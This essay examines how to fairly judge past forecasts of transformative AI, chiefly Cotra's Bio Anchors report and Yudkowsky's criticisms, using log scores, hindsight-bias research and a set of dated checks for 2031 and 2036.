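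This matters for Bio Anchors because Cotra states her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms. If no amount of computation would make those algorithms transformative, then 3 × 10^34 FLOP is meaningless as a requirement. Mark Xu, replying to a similar objection, suggested that researchers usually find algorithms suited to the computation they have, so performance keeps rising with compute even though each algorithm stops improving. On that account, the requirement is still meaningful as a point on the trend, though running 2020 algorithms with that much computation might not produce transformative AI.

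Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's median because it was 32 years away, and Charles Platt had observed that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Alexander checked Platt's rule and found it only roughly true. Moravec and Kurzweil each chose a date 22 years ahead. Matthew Barnett analysed a larger set of predictions and, after dropping those later than 2100, found a median of 25 years. Cotra doesn't fit the rule well either, since two years after her report she moved her median to 2040, only 18 years ahead.

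### What has happened since bears on part of it

Cotra came close on the size of the largest training run in 2025, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which Yudkowsky had said was hard to graph. Her third estimate, the amount of compute TAI needs, can't be tested until TAI arrives.

Alexander's evidence that the premises held therefore comes mostly from the part of the model that doesn't involve biology. John Crox's date of 2030 doesn't support the brain comparison, because Crox replaced the requirement with his own judgment of what AI systems could do in 2024. Alexander says on Astral Codex Ten that the anchors match how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but he formed this impression in 2026. He concedes that the average of the anchors may have turned out to be sensible by luck.

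One of Yudkowsky's narrower claims has held up well. He wrote in 2021 that even a modest advance within deep learning would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut costs by more than half every two years. Epoch AI has measured algorithmic progress at 3x a year, which cuts costs by a factor of nine every two years. His example of such an advance was mixture-of-experts models, though he said he didn't really expect them to go anywhere. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts their gain at about a factor of 3.

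Another of his guesses is harder to judge. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stall at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. AI systems have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but nobody has built a brain-sized copy of GPT-3, and developers have added new kinds of training. People who disagree about whether scaling was enough or the additions were essential can therefore cite the same systems as evidence.

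The same difficulty affects the dispute about paradigm shifts. Yudkowsky expected researchers to abandon the approach Cotra was extrapolating before it reached AGI at her pace. Alexander says no such shift has come. He counts only two breaks in the trends, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024 in time horizons, when reasoning models appeared. These models learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering, so developers can improve their answers by using more compute on each one. Alexander thinks the 2024 break was too small to count and concerned a quantity Cotra wasn't measuring. The reply to his article treats it as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, because developers can now scale two things instead of one.

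Yudkowsky's 2021 text can be read as counting reasoning models as a paradigm shift or as excluding them. His examples of past shifts were large, such as the move from programs that search through chess positions to huge networks that learn from data. Reasoning models are still huge networks that learn from data, so they aren't a shift of that kind. But he also called better mixture-of-experts techniques "a relatively small paradigm shift", and reasoning models easily count as a shift by that standard. He gave no test for what counts, so neither side can show whether reasoning models were a shift. The only date he gave was 2040, with question marks after it. He wrote that if AI trained by today's methods ended the world, it would probably do so before about then, too soon for anyone to find a more efficient method. The absence of a shift by 2026 therefore wouldn't count against him.

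Alexander credits him with a broader argument that either deep learning would pay off quickly or people would find something better before the 2050s, and either way AI would come sooner than Cotra thought. But deep learning could also stall and its replacement take decades. Alexander raised this possibility himself in 2022, and pointed out that Moravec's mistake was to expect AI too early.

### The dates Yudkowsky gave

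Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he had never tried to settle on a median year and thought naming years was harmful. He admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. He has also made several statements that include dates.

| When | What he said | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, aged 19 | 2020 was the most realistic estimate for AI that improves itself beyond us | Missed |
| 2017 | Even odds, in a bet with Bryan Caplan, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030 | Open |
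| December 2022 | A child conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten | Open |
| Before 2025 | 16% that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Happened |

The bet and the tweet were both partly jokes. He asked readers not to use the 1999 forecast against his later arguments, which is reasonable when judging those arguments. Someone judging his record as a forecaster should include it, as they would for anyone else.

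The Olympiad forecast is the easiest to score. Christiano had given the event 8%, half Yudkowsky's probability, so the result favors Yudkowsky's forecast by a likelihood ratio of 2. This is weak evidence, but both had given probabilities for the same question before the result.

A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* tried to turn the joking statements into a forecast. A child conceived in December 2022 would start kindergarten in September 2028, so the commenter read the tweet as a median of late 2028 and took 2028 to 2030 as Yudkowsky's range. The commenter compared this with Cotra's median, shifted six years later, to about 2056, and argued that Yudkowsky beats her only if an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone comes before 2037. The commenter put the chance of that at 55%, and so considered Yudkowsky "mildly ahead".

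The commenter didn't show how to get 2037. The halfway point between the medians is 2042 or 2043. Under the log score, the year when the lead changes depends on how sure Yudkowsky was, and he never said. If we shift the whole Bio Anchors curve six years later and compare it with the two invented rivals with a 2030 median, the confident rival, which puts two-thirds of its probability within three years of 2030, leads until 2037. The steady rival, which has the same chance every year, leads until 2042.

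The size of the lead matters as well as the date on which it changes hands.

| Such an AI arrives in | If Yudkowsky was confident | If he was only fairly sure |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | He gave that year 9 times Cotra's probability | 3 times |
| 2045 | Cotra gave it 17,000 times his | 1.6 times |

If these two years are typical early and late arrivals, with the commenter's probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less confident version of Yudkowsky's forecast has an expected log score 0.4 better than Cotra's, and the confident version's is about 3 worse. A 55% chance of winning therefore doesn't give him the better expected score unless his distribution was wide.

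Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is about human extinction, so it can only visibly resolve against him, because nobody would be left to record a win.

### Whether "I don't know" beats a wrong number

Yudkowsky denied making a rival forecast. He said it is better to admit ignorance than to say "a bunch of wrong stuff". He also said he had told Cotra that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on a direction, her timelines were too long.

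The commenter didn't accept this, pointing out that Yudkowsky had made the bet, written the tweet, and pushed back hard against 2050 while saying almost nothing against people who expected AI by 2027. The commenter added that Yudkowsky was calling those who had believed in 2050 fools, which would be unfair if AGI arrived after 2037, so he must be fairly sure that it won't. Another commenter suggested that he could criticise the reasoning without choosing a direction by saying that if AGI does come late, it won't be for Cotra's reasons. Yudkowsky replied that when someone offers a median and he calls it invalid, they are entitled to ask which way it is wrong.

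Yudkowsky's own 2021 dialogue contains the best argument against treating ignorance as a neutral position, which is that any probability distribution is confident about something. One of its characters claims that a less confident person should always spread out their forecast, which moves the median later. Yudkowsky responds with the example of someone whose median for AGI is 50,000 years away. That distribution is extremely wide, but it gives AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, which is a very confident claim.

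"I don't know" can't be scored as a forecast until someone turns it into probabilities. One crude way is to spread the probability of TAI evenly over the 80 years from 2021 to 2100, which gives each year 1.25%. Bio Anchors gives 1% a year through 2030, between 1.5% and 2.1% a year from 2031 to 2052, and about 0.6% a year after that. The even spread will therefore score slightly better than Bio Anchors if TAI arrives by 2030, and worse if it arrives in the following two decades. The comparison depends on ending the range at 2100, which is itself a guess.

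A forecaster who declines to give a number avoids blame for a wrong one, and Yudkowsky is right that this can be the wiser choice. But that forecaster can't claim credit if the date turns out to be early.

### How knowing the result changes the verdict

In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how probable each of several endings had been. He told some students that a particular ending had happened and asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Those students gave the ending he named, whichever it was, a higher probability than students who weren't told an ending did.

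Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would come of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to the things they believed had happened. In later work with Paul Slovic, Fischhoff found that the effect shrank when people first explained how the opposite result could have come about.

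In the dispute over Bio Anchors, Yudkowsky misremembered superforecasters as giving AI a 1% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. The tournament's organisers gave the figure as 2.3%, and a commenter who looked at the tournament report calculated at least 5%, because the superforecasters' 5th percentile for the date was 2025. The log scores for those three figures are −4.6, −3.8 and −3.0. All three are bad, but relying on Yudkowsky's memory would make the forecast look worse than it was.

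Philip Tetlock found that when the forecasts of the political experts he studied failed, many said that they had been almost right, that they were only wrong about the timing, that an outside shock had intervened, or that they had made the more forgivable mistake. Experts whose forecasts had failed used these defences more than those whose forecasts had come true. Any of these excuses can be true in a particular case, but people apply them to one side only.

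In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky wrote that somebody in 2040 would look back and say everything had gone according to trend since 2020, but that nobody could say in advance which trend that person would pick.

### Five questions to ask of a verdict

These findings suggest five questions, each of which blocks one way of being wise after the event:

1. Did the forecaster state the prediction, with a date, before the evidence came in?
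2. Do the forecast and the evidence concern the same event?
3. Who chose the evidence, and when?
4. Would the opposite outcome have counted against the forecast?
5. Does the verdict credit the method or the answer?

| Claim | Stated beforehand? | Same event? | Evidence chosen by | Could the opposite count against it? | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander: premises held, date 20 years late | Yes, 2020 | Inputs yes; date no | Alexander in 2026, from inputs Cotra had named | Inputs yes; date not yet | Method |
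| Reply: Cotra wrong, Yudkowsky right | Hers yes; his as a direction only | No | The critic in 2026, from current opinion | Not for decades | Answer |
| Yudkowsky: the date was badly derived | Yes, 2021 | Doesn't depend on one | Yudkowsky in 2021, from older failures | No | Method |
| Shah: the best of a poor set | No list of rivals | Doesn't depend on one | Shah in 2025 | Yes, if a rival method did better | Method |
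| Commenter: Yudkowsky wins only before 2037 | Yes, but from jokes | Yes, after translation | The commenter in 2025, before the outcome | Yes | Answer |

Alexander's judgment of Cotra's inputs is well supported. She named them in advance, other people measured them, and if companies had stopped paying for larger training runs, her critics would rightly have counted it against her. He also included the input she got badly wrong. His claim that her forecast was "twenty years late" is weaker, because it compares a TAI forecast with current guesses about AGI. If TAI arrives in 2045, her median will have been seven years late.

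The claim that Yudkowsky was simply right is the hardest to support. In 2021 he said that Cotra's timelines were too long and that his own median was well before 2050. Most of the evidence that he was right is that other people have shortened their forecasts. If they lengthen them again next year, the verdict will change even though the two original forecasts will be the same.

Yudkowsky also criticized how Cotra derived her date. He wrote that someone who spreads their bets widely enough may be right by coincidence, so he would still call the method bad even if TAI were known to arrive in 2052. That is consistent, but it means that TAI's arrival date can neither vindicate nor refute him on this point. The kind of evidence Shah asked for could decide it. If the efficiency gap between natural and man-made things turned out to be stable across many fields and several decades, we could learn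 something from brains about the compute AI needs. If the gap varied by many factors of ten, Yudkowsky would be right that we can't.

Shah's defence needs a list of rival methods and their results, which he didn't give. The list would include the superforecasters of 2022, who did much worse than Cotra on spending, and Kokotajlo, who did better than Cotra on dates by changing the numbers in her spreadsheet. Kokotajlo's result can be evidence for Cotra's method even though it is evidence against her answer.

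Both sides also cited relevant examples that they had not named as tests beforehand. A commenter defended Open Philanthropy with Cotra's $1 billion forecast and with the profits that the foundation's advisers had made by investing on the expectation that AI would progress faster than markets predicted. Yudkowsky replied by citing a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited people to change its views and, he said, gave all the prize money to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk.

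### The defence that the forecast was wide

Defenders of Bio Anchors often say that it gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, so an arrival around 2030 wouldn't contradict it. The forecast was on record and concerned the right event. But if an arrival in 2052 or 2090 would also have been consistent with the forecast, then being consistent with an arrival in 2030 doesn't count in its favor.

Yudkowsky dismissed this defence. He imagined a ship that has hit an iceberg, and an important-looking passenger announcing a 10% chance that it will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. His complaint is about how the other passengers will respond, which matters for judging the announcement as advice, but the quality of a probability doesn't depend on what people do with it.

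A forecast that spreads its probability over many years deserves some credit if the event comes well before its median, and a judge can calculate how much. Cotra's Bio Anchors report gave an 8% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by the end of 2030, with a median of 2052. A forecaster who used the same median and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five years would have given it about one chance in 185,000. If TAI arrives by then, Cotra will deserve far more credit than that forecaster, but about a sixth as much as a rival who gave it 50%.

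The defence becomes testable if whoever makes it names the outcomes that would have been a serious miss. Bio Anchors gave TAI about a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so an arrival before then would be a serious miss. No late date would be, because the forecast put 22% on TAI arriving after 2100 or never. Defenders who say that the forecast was wide enough to allow for 2030 should also admit that it was wide enough to allow for a century without TAI, and Yudkowsky's defenders should admit the same about "I don't know".

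## Giving each report a fair verdict

A judge who has asked the five questions can spot an unfair verdict but still has to write a fair one. The six reports need different treatment because only two forecast when AI will arrive. Roodman projected economic growth, and the arrival date will settle the questions in the other three only partly or not at all.

### What a verdict should contain

A judge should start by copying the forecast onto a record card as its author stated it, with the event, the date and the conditions. Private views are hard to judge this way. A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously. The commenter said they wanted this kept quiet for fear that others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. Another commenter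 wished people would publish hashes of such beliefs. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Anyone who later sees the text can check that it gives the same code, so forecasters can prove what they wrote without revealing it early. Without a hash or a dated document, a judge can't credit a private view.

The judge also needs to compare each report with a rival forecast or a simple baseline from the same period. Even if Cotra's median is later than most forecasts made in 2026, that is a different fault from being later than most made in 2020.

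A report's inputs, structure (how the author combines the inputs into an answer) and distribution should each get a separate grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* also grades numerical and descriptive predictions separately. A single grade for Bio Anchors would hide the difference between Cotra's good forecast of spending and her bad forecast of algorithmic progress.

Some marks rest on years of measurement and others on an opinion about something nobody has observed, so the judge should say how firm each mark is. When giving the marks, the judge should also set a date to review them, before anyone knows which month's news will favour which forecaster.

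A forecaster deserves some credit for making a claim that others can check, because otherwise people who make no such claims would have the best records. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some of this credit for forecasting powerful AI by early 2027, though Redwood expected the forecast to be wrong.

### What else was on offer at the time

The crudest baseline comes from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies it to AGI, defined as programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. The rule assumes that each year of research has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance was equally likely before research began. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). AI research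 began in 1956, so there had been 64 years of failure by 2020, giving a chance of 1/66 for the next year. The chance of success within the next m years is m/(m + 65), which gives 20% by 2036.

| Forecast | Event | What it gave |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, survey published in 2017 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median about 2061 |
| Same survey, different wording | Machines could do every occupation | Median about 2138 |
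| Laplace's rule, applied in 2020 | AGI | 20% by 2036, median 2085, 55% by 2100 |
| Bio Anchors, 2020 | Compute for TAI becomes affordable | 18% by 2036, median 2052, 78% by 2100 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors, 2021 | AGI | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | TAI | 3.75% by 2070 |

Bio Anchors gives almost the same probability for 2036 as Laplace's rule, which uses no information about computers. The two forecasts will therefore score about the same at the 2036 deadline, whatever happens. They differ in the 2040s, when Bio Anchors gives each year about 2% and Laplace's rule gives less than half of that. If Cotra's method added anything to the simple rule, arrival in the 2040s would show it.

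The superforecasters disagreed with Cotra much more strongly. Bio Anchors gives about a 60% chance of TAI by 2070. If TAI arrives by then, Cotra will have given that outcome about 16 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If it doesn't, they will have given that outcome 2.4 times as much probability as she did.

Some people at the time expected AI sooner than Cotra did, including Kokotajlo, whose median was about 2030. A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed to a 2017 paper, written for Finland's foreign ministry with two Oxford groups, that mentioned a 50% chance of AGI before 2040. A judge who compares Cotra only with Kokotajlo is choosing the comparison after seeing whose forecast now looks best. Her forecast was earlier than those from the researchers surveyed in 2016, the superforecasters and Laplace's rule.

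Another commenter in the same discussion argued that Bio Anchors moved readers in the right direction, because many people in the effective altruism movement then had longer timelines. Cotra also disclosed in footnotes that advisers she respected expected TAI sooner than she did, although those footnotes can't be scored because they give no probabilities.

### Bio Anchors

| Component | Mark | How firm the mark is |
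|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run, to 2025 | Good | Firm |
| Spending after 2025 | None yet | Check in 2031 |
| Price of compute | Rate slightly too slow, starting price almost ten times too high | Firm |
| Algorithmic progress | Poor: rate too slow and ceilings too low | Firm on the rate, fairly firm on the ceilings |
| Structure | Good, with one serious omission | Moderate |
| Compute requirements (the anchors) | None yet | Nobody can mark them before TAI |
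| Distribution | Too narrow | Fairly firm |
| Median of 2052 | None yet | Depends on which newer forecast the judge trusts |

The spending forecast gets a good mark because the alternatives did so badly. Cotra's figure for 2025 was two and a half times the cost of GPT-4.5. The superforecasters of 2022, as a commenter quoted them, expected the largest run to cost $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, but GPT-4.5 had already passed $300 million in February 2025.

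In Cotra's model, affordable compute and better algorithms together determine when TAI arrives. AI has kept improving as both have grown, and Astral Codex Ten counts this heavily in Cotra's favour. The model omits the possibility that AI speeds up AI research before TAI arrives, and Shah blames this omission most for Cotra's late dates. The mark for this structure is only moderately firm because AI could keep improving this way for years and then stall for lack of something that more compute can't provide.

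*Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a comment on Alexander's article, suggests that social pressure may have determined Cotra's answer in advance, which would undermine all of these marks. If she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted some other number until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter doesn't accuse her of deliberate deception or claim to know which explanation is true.

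If the commenter is right, correcting one input and rerunning the model doesn't show what Cotra would have published. Her 2022 revision is some evidence against the commenter's idea, because she changed several inputs in the same direction and let the median move ten years. Someone protecting an answer would have made the changes cancel out. But she also suspected that she had revised too little. Dated drafts of her spreadsheet from 2019 and 2020 would be better evidence than either fact.

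### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. Each year the person learns only how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet.

He rejected Laplace's rule because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. He replaced 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, 1/X. After n years of failure, the probability of success within the next m years is then

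m / (X + n + m − 1)

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson looked at how often ambitious research goals succeed and chose X = 300, which gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4%, by 2036. With X = 100 the probability is 9%, and with X = 1,000 it is 1.5%.

These figures count every year as one attempt. Davidson also counted attempts by effort, treating each 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the compute of the largest training run, as one attempt. Both quantities were growing fast, so more attempts fit in before 2036. The probability rises to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. He gave the three versions equal weight, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%.

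A judge can fairly hold him to the inputs he gives his imagined person. In his central case, the largest training run costs $1 billion by 2036. GPT-4.5's training cost had reached 40% of that by early 2025, and on Epoch AI's trend, spending passed $1 billion in early 2026. This was a large miss, but it hardly affects his forecast. Raising the assumed spending from $100 million to $100 billion moves the compute version from 11% to 20%. That version has less than a third of the weight, so the overall figure moves by less than three percentage points.

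His choice of X can also be tested before AGI arrives. Davidson proposed listing the developments that people in 1920 expected to be important in the 20th century and checking how well his method would have predicted them. He also suggested counting how often scientific fields achieve their central aims. If far more than one in 300 fields succeeds in a typical year, his central forecast was too low.

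It would be unfair to mark him down because AI systems now pass examinations or write software, since he presented his result as a starting point to update with evidence of that kind. He also accepted that the method is of little use when people can measure how far a project has come, or when there will be clear warning signs before it is completed. It would be a mistake to keep quoting his 8% as a full forecast when such measurements exist.

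The method also has the odd effect of lowering the forecast as years pass without AGI. Davidson calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Cotra and Karnofsky have both raised their probabilities for 2036 since 2020, because they take into account what AI can do.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method "useless", arguing that research has no clear-cut "first trial" and so that trial's probability means nothing. Davidson had anticipated this objection. He replied that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a probability curve for how much effort AGI will take, and that the curve can be sensible even if no such trials exist. This answers the objection, but the forecast still depends on X, which he admitted choosing by judgment.

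His defensible range for the probability of AGI by 2036 ran from 1% to 18%, and evidence from the next ten years won't narrow it much. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, that would favour 1% over 18% by a factor of only 1.2. If AGI does arrive by then, Laplace's rule, which he dismissed as too generous, will have assigned it 2.5 times the probability he did.

### The two growth reports

Roodman's model predicts world output, which statisticians measure every year. Output fell by about 3% in 2020, rose by about 6% in 2021 and has grown by roughly 3% a year since. Neither a steady-growth model nor Roodman's accelerating one predicted the pandemic, so 2020 and 2021 don't help to choose between them.

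His central projection runs off to infinity in the 2040s. On a path like that, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the number of years left:

growth in year t = c / (T − t)

Here T is the year in which the path reaches infinity and c is a constant. For a simplified version, suppose T is 2047 and growth was 3% in 2020. The table compares this path with steady growth of 3%. I assume yearly growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

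| Years | Average growth on the accelerating path | Likelihood ratio for steady growth, if growth averages 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| 2027–2031 | 4.5% | 13 |
| 2032–2036 | 6.3% | More than 100,000 |

A judge can learn almost nothing from the years so far but will learn a great deal from 2027 to 2036. The ratios apply only to the simplified path. Roodman's full model includes random shocks that allow for slow spells, so it would give smaller ratios. Slow growth until 2036 would still be strong evidence against an explosion in the 2040s by the route he projected. It would be weaker evidence against TAI, which could arrive after a long period of ordinary growth.

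Davidson's report on explosive growth claims that AI could plausibly raise growth to ten times its present rate if it were able to replace most workers. No such AI exists, so world output since 2021 doesn't test the claim.

Partial automation wouldn't test Davidson's argument either. Suppose the economy needs a fixed mix of tasks, AI takes over half of them at almost no cost, and the displaced workers move to the other half. Output doubles once and then stops accelerating. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would be remarkable but far below the 20% or more that Davidson discussed. If growth stayed in single digits for a decade after AI could do nearly all jobs, with no laws holding the technology back, that would be strong evidence against his argument. He said only that fast growth was plausible, so a judge can find his reasoning wrong but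 can't score it as a probability.

### Carlsmith's two reports

Carlsmith's median estimate was that a computer would need about 10^15 FLOP per second to do what a brain does, which comes to about 10^24 FLOP over 30 years. Training GPT-3 took roughly a third of that total, and training GPT-4 took at least 20 times as much as the total. AI training therefore passed the 30-year total somewhere between the two models without producing a machine that could do everything a person can.

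An AI system that falls short on a fast enough computer doesn't count against Carlsmith's estimate, because the system may have the wrong program. He estimated how powerful a computer would have to be if somebody had the right program for it, and left aside how hard that program would be to find.

AI progress can therefore show only that his estimate is too high. If a system matched people in every kind of mental work while running at 10^11 FLOP per second, the bottom of his range, 10^13, would be too high. No failure of AI can show that the range is too low. Evidence from neuroscience could show either, and the estimate should not be graded until there is such evidence or such a system.

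His other report put the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5% by 2070. To judge it, split the figure in two:

P(catastrophe by 2070) = P(capable systems by 2070) × P(catastrophe, given such systems)

Suppose capable systems had a 60% chance of existing by 2070, as Bio Anchors implies for TAI. The second factor is then 5/60, or about 8%. A judge who becomes certain that capable systems will arrive before 2070 should raise Carlsmith's total from 5% to about 8% at most. Only evidence about the second factor, such as whether capable systems seek power and whether their developers can stop them, could raise it to 50%.

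The two factors aren't completely separate. If AI arrives sooner, people have less time to prepare, which might raise the second factor too. A judge who thinks so should say by how much, since the arrival date doesn't determine it.

Yudkowsky's complaint about the report concerned the second factor. He accused Carlsmith of the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which someone breaks an event into many steps, gives each a modest probability and multiplies them into a small number. Five steps at 60% each give 8%. If each step becomes 90% likely once the previous ones have happened, the result is 59%. Carlsmith's critics can test the accusation as the early steps occur by checking whether the later ones then look much more probable than he said.

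In that discussion, one commenter who defended Bio Anchors thought Carlsmith's predictions had turned out a lot worse than Cotra's. Another recalled that most people making AI-risk grants at Open Philanthropy had higher estimates of the danger than Carlsmith. Shah still thought 10% looked fine, because so little evidence about the risk had come in. None of them had an outcome to judge by. If 2070 passes without a catastrophe, Carlsmith will have given that outcome 1.9 times as much probability as someone who put the risk at 50%.

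### Whether Bio Anchors bounds the date

Karnofsky defended a narrower claim for Bio Anchors than most of its critics attacked. He contrasted it with climate models, which estimate each major factor that could make the future hotter or cooler and combine them into a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out factors he considered almost certain to matter, so he used it to set limits on reasonable opinion, which he gave as ranges for 2036, 2060 and 2100.

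Karnofsky's limits did rule out some probabilities, although critics can reply that a forecast that doesn't pinpoint a date is impossible to refute. In 2021 he set 50% as the upper limit on the probability for 2036. His present probability is higher, so by his own later judgment that limit was too low.

His reasons for the limit had little to do with brains. He thought 15 years might be too short to gather the right data and training environments, that long training tasks might need too much compute, and that nothing suggested a new approach would appear in time. The biological comparisons are more useful for limiting how late the forecast should go. It would be surprising if developers could afford as much computation as all animals have ever done and still had too little. But the comparisons don't show how little computation a clever enough program might need.

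The limits for 2060 and 2100 are therefore better supported than the one for 2036, although they also depend on compute being the main obstacle. Karnofsky conceded that AI might be unable to learn some tasks even with huge amounts of trial and error, in which case plentiful compute doesn't limit the date. Nobody can test the 2060 or 2100 limit for decades.

### Judging the forecasts and the grants separately

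Yudkowsky's main criticism was that Open Philanthropy's forecasts determined who got money. Karnofsky replied that the quality of a forecast doesn't establish whether a decision was good. He compared himself to a financial trader, who has to know whether to buy a stock and how to protect against losses but doesn't need a full probability distribution for its price.

A made-up example shows when he would be right. Suppose a foundation can fund either an early project, worth 10 units if TAI arrives by 2036, or a late project, worth 2 units if TAI arrives after that. Each is worth nothing otherwise. The early project is the better choice when the probability of TAI by 2036 is above 2/12, or 17%. Cotra's model gave 18% and Cotra herself about 15%, so the choice depends on which number the foundation uses. If the early project were worth 30 units instead, the threshold would fall to 2/32, or 6%,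 and Davidson's 8%, Cotra's 15% and Karnofsky's present figure of over 50% would all favor the early project.

People who knew the foundation described something closer to the second case. One commenter said staff put extra effort into scenarios with early AI and high risk because they thought those scenarios were easier to influence. The commenter said the foundation's AI safety grants would have been massively different if staff had only done what was best for a world with AI more than 30 years away and a risk below 10%.

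The separation isn't complete, though. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas even if he had thought TAI less than 10% likely by 2036, but that his higher estimate was important to giving AI as much priority as he planned to. So Yudkowsky is right that forecasts affected Open Philanthropy's spending, and in this instance they increased its spending on AI.

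Yudkowsky also thought that grantees learn what a funder wants to hear. Shah, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, recalled his frustration when a staff member refused to tell him the foundation's view on a question so that grantees wouldn't adopt it. Someone who worked on Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which gave shorter timelines, said that its basic argument was already in a spreadsheet by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT made such views popular. These accounts make deliberate suppression less likely, but they don't show that researchers never shaped their work to please the funder.

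Yudkowsky also argued that whether the foundation's caution was excusable depends on whether people would have taken the danger more or less seriously without it. He thought that funders who consider AI distant and pay for papers "just in case" tend to get harmful papers. Karnofsky believes that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy. Both men are assessing their own side's decisions.

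To audit the grants fairly, an auditor would need the proposals that Open Philanthropy rejected, the reasons it recorded at the time and an estimate of what other funders would have done. The auditor would also need to know which number the decision-makers had seen. Epoch AI believed that Bio Anchors had strongly influenced AI safety researchers, although probably few had read all of its 200-odd pages. Readers who remembered "18% by 2036" could have made different decisions from those who remembered "2052".

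### What to check in 2031 and 2036

The first useful test of Bio Anchors in 2031 is the size of the largest training run. Cotra expected spending to double only every two years after 2025, which gives an $8 billion run in 2031 and about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If training compute instead keeps growing 3.5x a year from its 2025 level, the largest run will use about 10^30 FLOP, or about 50 times as much, so even a rough estimate should distinguish the two. A small run wouldn't prove her right if companies had shifted computing power from training to answering questions, so a judge should also check how much they spend on answering questions.

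Her ceilings on algorithmic progress can be tested at about the same time. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the total improvement since 2020 will pass 100,000-fold, the highest ceiling she set for any anchor, around the end of 2030.

| Report | What to check | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, 2031 | Largest training run | About 2 × 10^28 FLOP | About 10^30 FLOP |
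| Bio Anchors, 2031 | Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Progress has levelled off | More than 100,000-fold, still rising |
| Semi-informative priors, 2031 | Success rate of other ambitious research goals | Near one in 300 a year | Several times higher or lower |
| Roodman's growth model, 2031 | Average world growth, 2027–2031 | 4.5% or more | 3% or less |
| Roodman's growth model, 2036 | Average world growth, 2032–2036 | 6% or more | 3% or less |
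| Explosive growth, 2036 | Growth after AI can do nearly all jobs, if it can by then | 20% a year or more | Single digits for a decade, so no verdict before the 2040s |
| Brain compute, 2031 and 2036 | Computing speed of any AI that matches people at all mental work | Within 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second | Far below 10^13 |
| Power-seeking risk, 2031 and 2036 | How capable systems behave and whether developers can control them | Power-seeking is rare and easy to correct | Power-seeking is common and survives attempts to remove it |

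For the two reports that forecast when AI will arrive, the judge should also record whether the event has happened. The table gives the probability each forecast assigned to arrival by each of the two dates. The steady rival is the invented forecast with a 2030 median.

| Forecast | By the end of 2031 | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rival | 53% | 67% |
| Laplace's rule | 14% | 20% |
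| Bio Anchors | 10% | 18% |
| Semi-informative priors | About 6% | 8% |

If the event has happened by the end of 2036, the steady rival will lead Bio Anchors by a factor of 3.7, and Bio Anchors will lead Davidson's report by a factor of 2.3. If it hasn't, Bio Anchors will lead the steady rival by a factor of 2.5, and Davidson's report will lead Bio Anchors by a factor of 1.1. Davidson forecast AGI, which could arrive some years before the growth that defines TAI, the event Cotra forecast. So by the end of 2036, AGI could have arrived, which would count against Davidson's report, while TAI had not.
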